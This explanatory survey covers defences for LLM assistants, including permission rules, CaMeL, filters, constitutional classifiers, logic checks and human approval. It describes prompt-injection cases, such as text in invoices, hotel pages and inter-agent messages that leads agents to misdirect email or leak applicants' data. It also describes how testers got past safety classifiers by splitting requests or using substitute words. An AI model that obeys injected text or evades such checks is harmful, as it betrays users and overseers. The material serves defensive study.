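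Rules written by a model did less well. Those from OpenAI's o1 stopped 87 per cent of the risky code. Some were too narrow and covered only the files named in its examples. Others were too broad. For instance, o1 turned a guideline about dangerous spills into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant.

Progent uses a model to write rules too, but limits what the model can change. Its rules list tools and the permitted values of their arguments, and code blocks every call that no rule allows. The model drafts the first set of rules from the user's request and may propose changes after each tool result. A solver, a program that can prove or disprove logical statements, then compares the two versions. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, code accepts a new policy *P′* automatically only if

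A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it allows any call that the old one blocked. An injected instruction might cause the model to propose wider rules, but they cannot take effect without that approval. The formula does not show that the first policy, which a model also drafted, was narrow enough.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining failures there involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Manually written rules eliminated these failures.

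To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the low attack rates came largely from the model's judgement in drafting the rules and do not test the guarantee itself. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions, which suggests that reviewing them would be manageable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the same weak points: Progent's guarantee depends on complete and correct rules, which people find hard to write, and hostile text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to loosen them.

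### Separating the plan from untrusted data

A rule about tools and arguments usually doesn't cover where an argument came from. Suppose the lecturer tells the assistant to ask the hotel for a corrected invoice, using the email address on the old one. The assistant needs permission to send an email, and it must take the address from a document that an outsider wrote.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing this work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads the invoice but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the result by a label, such as "address 1", and never receives the text, so text injected into the invoice cannot make it add a step, such as looking up a colleague's claims. But the injected text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address,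 and the privileged model would then send the email there.

Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2025 and designed CaMeL to remove it. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before any tool runs. For the lecturer's request it might write:

```
invoice = readInvoice("R-118")
address = quarantinedModel("Find the hotel's email address", invoice)
sendEmail(to=address, body="Please send a corrected invoice.")
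```

A special interpreter then runs the program line by line and attaches tags to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The tags on *invoice* carry over to *address* because *address* depends on *invoice*. Before sendEmail runs, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the tags and the address. The university's policy might allow an address already on its list of hotels and prompt the lecturer about any other.

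CaMeL has two protections. The fixed plan stops outside text from adding tool calls, and the policies stop the planned calls from sending data to the wrong place. If the plan contains a choice, outside text can still influence which branch the program takes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the user asked the system to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool. Without policies, an attack succeeded even though the program ran exactly as planned.

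The same work reran CaMeL with and without the policies. With one model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the policies were off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer of the users' tasks.

The original tests showed a similar loss. In a comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, give these figures:

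| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Successful attacks | 57.7% | 0% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones, so the two columns come from different runs. Even so, the results suggest that CaMeL lowers task success mainly when there is no attack. Under attack, the undefended agent did no better than CaMeL on its ordinary tasks and also followed more than half of the injected instructions. CaMeL's zero rate of successful attacks is less conclusive, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that the attacks in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks are weak.

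CaMeL also uses more computation. In its designers' tests, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The increase can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output grew from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, although the version with CaMeL had up to five attempts at each task.

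CaMeL reduces task success less with newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for tool results it has never received, so the researchers had to document the exact format of every tool's output. A developer would have to do the same.

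When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. By contrast, 138 attacks succeeded in *The LLMbda Calculus*, probably because they changed the data in a planned call, which only policies can prevent, while most AgentDojo attacks need a call that the plan doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against treating it as immune, because attacks adapted to each model have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests.

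The attacks that still succeeded all exploited messages between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent, had it summarized, and included the summary in its instruction to a third agent. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, including injected text from the database, and emailed the applicants' information to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that whenever at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass results on in their instructions, some user request will let that data change another agent's plan.

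Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it with any of the five models, but it lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. A university that accepts messages from lecturers' personal agents should likewise treat those messages as data, even if they read like requests from staff.

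A developer can build such a system on an API but not inside a custom GPT. The travel-claims assistant hardly needs one as long as its only operation with a side effect takes a receipt number and the function checks everything else. The system becomes worthwhile when the assistant has to read outsiders' documents and then send messages or money to destinations given in those documents.

### Gateways for model traffic

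Permission rules can also control the use of the models themselves. A model gateway is a server through which all requests to the models pass. Without such a central system, each department in a university may have its own account with a model provider, its own password and its own records.

*LLMoxie* (Setiawan, Tambay and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that research software engineers built at the University of Washington. Applications send requests in OpenAI's API format to a single address, and the gateway forwards them to models on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud, or on the university's own computers. On the way, it checks who is making each request, limits requests and tokens per minute, enforces budgets for each person and team, masks personal data and logs usage. Because applications connect only to the gateway, the university can change providers without rewriting them.

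A gateway meets the reference monitor's first condition only for traffic that has to pass through it. The university can keep the providers' passwords on the gateway, so that its own applications can reach a model only that way. But it cannot stop staff from opening ChatGPT in a browser, and conversations with a custom GPT also bypass the gateway. This is a large gap. Setiawan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which scientists who write code overwhelmingly preferred general chat products in a browser to tools built into their programming software.

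A gateway also cannot replace the check in submitClaim, because it handles the text going to and from the model, while the payment happens in another system. It can block a lecturer's model calls once the month's budget for them is used up, but it has no information about whether a manager approved the hotel.

### Harm that permission rules miss

A permission rule applies only to tool calls that pass through the code enforcing it. Users can install Progent as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent's code. Shi and colleagues note that this version does not cover tools built into the agent, because calls to them bypass the proxy. Developers can cover those tools too by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

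The rule may also be wrong. Suppose the university's new expenses software stores amounts in pounds instead of pence. The Cedar rule now treats £840 as £8.40 and allows the claim without a manager's approval. A model that misreads amounts does so occasionally, but this fault affects every claim between £500 and £50,000 until someone notices it. Programmers should therefore rerun the tests with real records after every change to the systems that supply the rule's inputs.

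People with enough access can also change or remove a correct rule. Ansari found that 15 of 20 ways to govern deployed AI systems already had a commercial technical basis, but only if the organisation running the system cooperated. The claims rule protects the university from errors by the model and misuse by ordinary users, but not from an administrator who edits the rule file, unless another person has to approve the edit.

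Other harmful actions comply with every rule. An assistant that books hotels may choose an expensive one because the hotel's web page contains text written to influence the assistant. Progent would allow the booking, since it is within the limit and the lecturer asked for a hotel, and Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from their claims. A similar problem arises when the user asks an assistant to pay whatever amount an invoice states, and an attacker has written the invoice. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems all had trouble with this kind of case or excluded it, and suggests that it is a limit of methods that track where data comes from. The system correctly records that the amount came from the invoice, as the user intended, but it cannot tell whether the invoice is legitimate.

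Permission rules also don't check the assistant's replies. An injected sentence could lead the model to tell a lecturer to enter bank details on an outside website, without any tool call. The model could also wrongly tell a lecturer that the university doesn't pay for conference hotels. The lecturer may then never submit the claim, in which case the rule never runs.

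## Content filters and checking models

Permission rules don't check the assistant's replies, so a wrapper may also need filters. An input filter checks the user's message, and an output filter checks the model's reply. Developers who use an API can add both, because their code handles all the text. The builder of a custom GPT can't add either and depends on ChatGPT's existing filters.

### Scores, thresholds and kinds of filter

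Many filters give each text a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The developer sets a threshold, and the wrapper acts on any text that scores above it. It can block the text, have a model rewrite it, or escalate it to a person or a slower, more accurate check. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless text.

Some products limit the choice of threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test set for filters, notes that Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails don't return an explicit score. Azure does return severity levels, so *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold by blocking everything rated "Medium" or above.

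The simplest filter is a pattern rule, which searches for text of a fixed form, such as the 16 digits of a payment card. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but it misses a card number written out in words.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of permitted and forbidden text, so it can recognise wordings that nobody listed. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), a classifier's fixed categories and limited training data can leave gaps, especially for subtle harm and languages other than English. A classifier for hate speech and self-harm has no category for factual errors such as a wrong hotel limit.

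A judge is a second language model that receives the rules and the text and returns a verdict. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to check text against a policy. The university can write its own rule for the judge, such as "flag any reply that promises a payment". But the judge receives the rule as text, so it can misapply the rule just as the first model can, and an instruction injected into the text being checked may influence its verdict.

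A source check compares the reply with the documents it should be based on. A model usually splits the reply into separate claims and decides whether the retrieved passages support each one. If the assistant gives £250 as the London limit and the passage gives £190, the check can catch the error. If the search returns last year's policy and the assistant repeats its outdated limit of £150, the check cannot detect the error because the reply agrees with the passage.

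### Why most flagged messages can be harmless

Suppose staff send 1,000 messages, 10 of which break a rule, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the violations but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 messages. The filter flags about 58 messages, and only 9 of them are violations.

If *b* is the share of messages that break a rule, *r* the share of violations that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless messages it flags, then

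share of flags that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In the example this is about 15 per cent. A filter that caught every violation would raise it only to 17 per cent. Reducing the false-positive rate *f* from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent, because the filter would flag only about 14 messages. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for finance, health and law, therefore also measures how many violations a filter catches when it flags only 1 or 5 per cent of harmless texts. The paper's filter missed 10.5 per cent of the harmful texts in its specialist benchmark.

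Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire observed the same effect in real traffic. They replayed 150,454 messages from a product through Microsoft's filters. The output filter blocked about 172 replies, about 140 of them to harmless requests. Some of these blocks may have been correct, since a harmless request can produce a harmful reply. The labels are also uncertain, because privacy rules prevented people from reading the messages, so software classified them.

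### Filtering the message or the reply

Hu and colleagues also compared several ways to place a filter, using 1,250 hand-written conversations that included many harmful requests. People labelled the results. All figures are shares of the 1,250 conversations:

| Arrangement | Useful reply shown | Harmful reply shown | Harmless request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Input filter | 47.8% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
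| Output filter | 85.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both filters | 45.8% | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Output filter with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0% |

The input filter's low usefulness score is largely due to the scoring method, which counted the model's refusal of a harmful request as useful if it explained why, but did not count a standard block message. The input filter blocked half of all conversations, but few of those began with a harmless request. The output filter scored better because the model had already declined most harmful requests itself, which left fewer replies to block. However, an output filter cannot prevent the side effects of a tool the model has already called.

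In the last arrangement, a small model rewrote each flagged reply and the filter checked the new version once. Reviewers judged all 117 rewrites that reached users to be safe and relevant. The filter had never flagged the harmful replies that remained. A separate review found that some rewritten replies related to self-harm had lost the original's crisis-line information. A rewritten expenses reply could similarly lose the exception for London hotels, so rewrites should be checked for accuracy as well as harm.

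### Independent tests of guardrail products

Companies sell many of these filters as "guardrails" and often publish their own test results. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, who do not sell guardrails, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O* (2026). Some were specialised filters and others were general language models acting as judges.

The best specialised filter and the best general model did about equally well on plainly harmful messages. Qwen3Guard, the filter, detected 94.9 per cent of them in about 0.2 seconds each and flagged none of the 300 harmless messages. The general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5 per cent in about 0.7 seconds each and flagged 0.3 per cent of the harmless messages. But the test excluded borderline messages, and 300 harmless messages are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the filter would wrongly flag about ten of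 the 990 harmless messages in the earlier example, roughly as many as there are real violations.

The specialised filters did much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, for example through role-play or encoded text. Waibl and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests into such forms. Lakera Guard detected 95.3 per cent of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The median false-positive rate was 50.4 per cent for specialised filters and 14.2 per cent for general models, probably because many specialised filters react to a request's unusual form rather than its content. These rates don't apply to ordinary messages. A university may even prefer to block every encoded message, since lecturers have no need to encode a hotel claim.

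Specialised filters detected prompt injection better than general models did. PIGuard detected 92.1 per cent of the attacks with 0.3 per cent false positives, while the best general model detected 69.2 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the general models were prompted to look for harmful content, not injected instructions. PIGuard missed about one attack in thirteen, so an assistant that can send email would still need permission rules.

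A newer judge may also catch less. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless requests in jailbreak form than GPT-5.2 did (12.5 per cent against 15.9), but its detection rate was lower (86.4 against 90.5). Developers should therefore repeat their tests before switching to a new judge. They should also test on their own conversations, because *BELLS-O* did not include real traffic, agents with tools or attacks spread over several turns.

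### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its constitutional classifiers, strong filters with the narrow purpose of stopping Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated examples of each kind, and software added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. The researchers then trained one classifier to check the user's message and another to score the reply after every token and stop it as soon as the score passed a threshold.

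Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. That version refused too many ordinary requests, so the researchers trained a more practical one. With the new version, the model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. The new version also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

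One attack on the early version appeared to succeed because the software around the classifier let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Developers who add an output filter should therefore test both the filter and the code that stops the reply.

Later testers got past the two classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model reply in substitute words that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had one classifier check the reply together with the conversation. To reduce computation, they used a cascade, in which a check that needs very little computation covers all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. This first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to values the protected model already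 computes as it writes. It sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier.

| | Two separate classifiers | Final 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 3.5 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |

The 0.050 per cent includes correct refusals, so the false-refusal rate is at most that. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but their own results give 0.073 per cent for the older design. Most of the reduction therefore came from something other than the new design. The last row is less certain because the final system's rate is based on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. All these figures come from Anthropic.

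Waibl and colleagues left these classifiers out of their comparison because customers cannot buy them separately to use in other systems. A customer of a hosted model could not build the probe either, because the probe needs values from inside the model. But the university could build a simpler cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every reply and a more expensive judge checks only the replies it flags. The classifier could then have a low threshold, because the judge would clear many of the false alarms.

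### Why a second model may add little protection

If one filter misses 10 per cent of violations and a second filter misses 10 per cent independently, together they miss only 1 per cent. But models tend to make mistakes on the same texts. If each filter is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each filter misses 10 per cent of violations (*p* = 0.10) and the correlation between their misses is *ρ* = 0.56, about 6 per cent of violations get past both. The second filter then catches only about four in ten of the violations that the first one missed, compared with nine in ten if their misses were independent. A wrapper that blocks whatever either filter flags also produces the false alarms of both.

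The correlation of 0.56 is a real measurement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of replies and asked which was better. Each agreed with the reference answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express how much evidence a group of *n* judges provides, the researchers calculated an equivalent number of independent judges:

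n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges built from smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, was equivalent to about 3.5. These figures measure how much independent evidence a group provides, not how accurate it is. The three leading models' majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely better than their individual average of 92 per cent.

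Choosing models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. However, a mixed group of leading and small models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three leading models, because the small ones made more mistakes. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better.

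Wrong reference answers may explain part of the overlap in the judges' errors, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same items. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the reference answers hardly changed the correlation among the ten open judges. But such errors would have a larger effect on judges that disagree with the reference only 8 per cent of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. When one model graded others, it gave the less accurate ones too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have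 given. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between general language models and models designed for judging, so combining the two in a cascade gained little.

A second check adds more if it uses different evidence from the first. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and external classifier agreed with each other less than two external classifiers did, and the combination stopped more attacks. A judge that has only the conversation may accept a false statement such as "your claim has been filed", because nothing in the text contradicts it. Checking the claims database would expose the error.

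### Translating a written policy into logic

Some checks use a logical proof instead of a judge's opinion. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Bedrock Guardrails. As AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains, the customer uploads a policy document, from which the service extracts variables and logical rules. The customer then reviews and tests them. For travel claims, one rule might be:

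payable ↔ hasReceipt ∧ (amount ≤ 500 ∨ managerApproved)

This means that a claim is payable if and only if it has a receipt and either is for £500 or less or has a manager's approval. Suppose the assistant writes, "Your £640 claim is payable without your manager's approval." A language model translates this into *amount* = 640, *managerApproved* = false and *payable* = true. A solver then proves that these values contradict the rule. The service reports the contradiction and the rule involved, and the university's code either blocks the reply or has the model correct it.

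AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow the customer's rules. That promise is justified for the solver's proof, but not for the language model's translation of text into logic. For example, a lecturer might write, "I have the receipt for my £640 hotel, and my manager knows about the trip." If the language model translates the last part as *managerApproved* = true, the solver will correctly prove that the reply "your claim is payable" follows from the rule, and the service will return VALID even though no manager has approved the claim.

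AWS acknowledges that accuracy depends on the translation. Its programming interface returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each translation, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*. AWS also advertises its own figure of "up to 99% verification accuracy", which still allows for some errors.

A VALID result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, a student with a fake doctor's note claims to be allowed to hand in homework late. The check may accept the claim if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The service works only in English, needs the complete reply before it can start, and does not protect against prompt injection.

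The policy also needs translating, but only once, so people can compare the result with the original. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the underlying research, which uses language models to translate policy text into SMT-LIB, a standard format for solvers. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a similar method to turn an agent's written instructions into Cedar rules. Ordinary code rejects rules with syntax errors or contradictions, but a language model judges whether they preserve the original meaning. If the policy requires approval for claims "of £500 or more" and the rule requires it only above £500, the code will accept the rule. The finance office should therefore test claims of exactly £500.

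*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies formal logic to tool calls, using a human-reviewed policy and trusted records. A tool call already has named arguments, so no model has to interpret a sentence for each call. Automated Reasoning checks are better suited to replies that explain the policy, where a mistranslation could give a lecturer a wrong answer but could not release a payment.

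## Human approval and audit records

A person makes some of the decisions in a wrapper, such as whether to approve a claim above £500 or release a reply that a filter has flagged. The software has to wait for the decision, and the person has to notice anything wrong. In experiments, people have missed many of the errors they were shown, so the university also needs records to find out afterwards what happened.

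### How a claim waits for approval

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways for people to control agents. Runtime approval is the only one that pauses the agent so that a person can decide. For the £640 hotel claim, the pause works like this:

1. The model calls checkApproval, which finds that the claim is above £500 and has no approval.
2. The function saves an approval request with the status "waiting" and emails the manager a link.
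3. It returns "waiting for approval" and stops.
4. The manager logs in to the expenses system, reads the claim and approves or refuses it.
5. The system stores the decision. A durable workflow then continues by itself, while in a custom GPT the lecturer has to come back and ask the assistant to submit the claim.

The manager's decision never travels through the conversation, so a lecturer who writes "my manager has agreed" does not create an approval.

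Some systems, such as LangChain, let a reviewer edit a call's arguments before approving it, as well as simply approve or refuse it. Editing suits a draft email better than an expense claim, because a manager who corrected an amount could make it differ from the receipt. It is safer to return the claim with a comment to the lecturer who submitted it.

### Tying the approval to exact details

Suppose the manager approves £640 and the lecturer then replaces the receipt with one for £840. The state machine described earlier returns a changed claim to "received", but this works only if every program that can edit a claim also resets its state. A second safeguard is to store what the manager approved and compare it with the claim before payment:

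```
approve(claimNumber, detailsShown):
    store claimNumber, detailsShown, the manager's login and the time

submitClaim(claimNumber):
    approval = the unused approval for this claim
    current = employee, amount, receipt and bank account on file
    if there is no approval, or its details differ from current:
        return "refused: approval needed"
    mark the approval as used
    file exactly the details in current
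```

The stored copy has to contain the details shown on the manager's page, because the lecturer might edit the claim while the manager is reading it. The function also has to file the same values it compared. If it read the claim from the database again, it might file values that had changed since the comparison.

Longer arguments, such as an email with an attachment, need the same protection. An approval to "send report.csv" covers only a file name, and the agent could rewrite the file afterwards. The system can instead store a hash of the file, a short value calculated from its contents that in practice changes whenever the contents do.

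Even an unchanged file can be the wrong one to send. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text injected into a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the operation are permitted, so an approval prompt that shows only the final step gives the user no reason to refuse.

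### Confirmation settings in ChatGPT

The builder of a custom GPT controls user confirmation for its Actions with a flag in the OpenAPI document, `x-openai-isConsequential`. OpenAI states that if the flag is true, ChatGPT must get the user's confirmation before every call and doesn't show an "always allow" button. If it is false, ChatGPT shows the button, so the user can stop further prompts. If the flag is missing, ChatGPT treats GET operations, which normally only read data, as false and all others as true.

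These defaults depend on the type of web request, not on its effect. If planClaim, a harmless lookup, receives its details through a POST request, ChatGPT will ask for confirmation before running it unless the builder sets the flag to false. A badly designed GET operation that files a claim would get the "always allow" button. Builders should therefore set the flag on every operation.

The lecturer confirms the request and can notice that the model wrote £460 instead of £640, but has no authority to approve the claim. The flag also applies only to requests from ChatGPT, so submitClaim still has to look up the manager's approval.

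OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card for the apps in a plugin. The card shows the app and the proposed action. Depending on the account, users can have ChatGPT ask every time, only before changes, or only before riskier actions. Members of a managed workspace cannot select "Always allow" as a lasting choice. This protects the organisation but can annoy people who make many routine changes. In the forum thread *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user who approves every update to a project-planning page asks to be prompted only before destructive actions.

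Workspace agents have their own settings. Depending on the app, a builder can switch write actions from the default, "Always ask", to "Never ask" or set a rule for each action. Builders can also add constraints, such as allowing email only to addresses at one domain. According to OpenAI, the builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, ChatGPT generates a rule, and the builder reviews the rule. These constraints limit what the agent can request but not what it receives. An agent barred from searching for "confidential" can still receive a confidential email through another search.

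Approval is harder to arrange when an agent runs on a schedule, because nobody is there to give it. Glean, which sells a workplace assistant, lets a small set of write actions run in the background without confirmation. It can also notify users through an inbox that a run is blocked and waiting for them. A university should have runs wait for a person's approval before doing anything that leads to a payment.

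### How often people approve requests

The largest published figures on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask developers before running most commands. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and later gave a figure of 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines permission decisions by software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

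To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which now makes these decisions by default on several plans, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

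Anthropic was promoting that classifier, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers may be more careful with their own files. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which suggests that many users also want fewer prompts in real work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, a prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files.

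People without a software background also approve many unwanted actions. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of these seven actions. Some approvals may have been deliberate, because 88 per cent of these participants allowed the assistant to call the airport, which many people would consider helpful.

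Asking less often did not help in this experiment. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven unwanted actions, and the participants approved 46 per cent of the unwanted ones. Participants in a third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's results don't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts for managers who review claims all day.

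### Professionals who receive faulty advice

Expense reviewers judge recommendations, so their task is closer to a doctor using a diagnostic assistant than to a developer clicking on a prompt. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians.

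The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model. Since some didn't consult it and the advice for half the flawed group's cases contained no errors, the effect on a physician who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the average.

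However, the trial does not show that the physicians would have done better without the model. The comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap may come from losing that help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes an experiment that does include a comparison with no advice. In this simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without advice.

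Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The study did not involve a language model, and few hospitals would keep using a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. But a manager who has approved a hundred correct claims in a row may have come to trust the system, as the radiologists did after ten correct suggestions.

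### Reviews that catch more errors

Reviewers do better with more of the relevant facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and had each of them judge six safe and six unsafe requests from an agent:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
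| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original restriction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen replaced the chronological log with linked events and a single statement, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement had already come from the additional facts. The further gain from rearranging them is uncertain, because the interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even on the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The study had only 20 people per screen and an unrealistically high share of unsafe requests, so the figures will not carry over exactly to an expenses office.

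Warnings about particular cases may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, the average of three other models' ratings, shown with a traffic-light colour. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than ones they would have made themselves.

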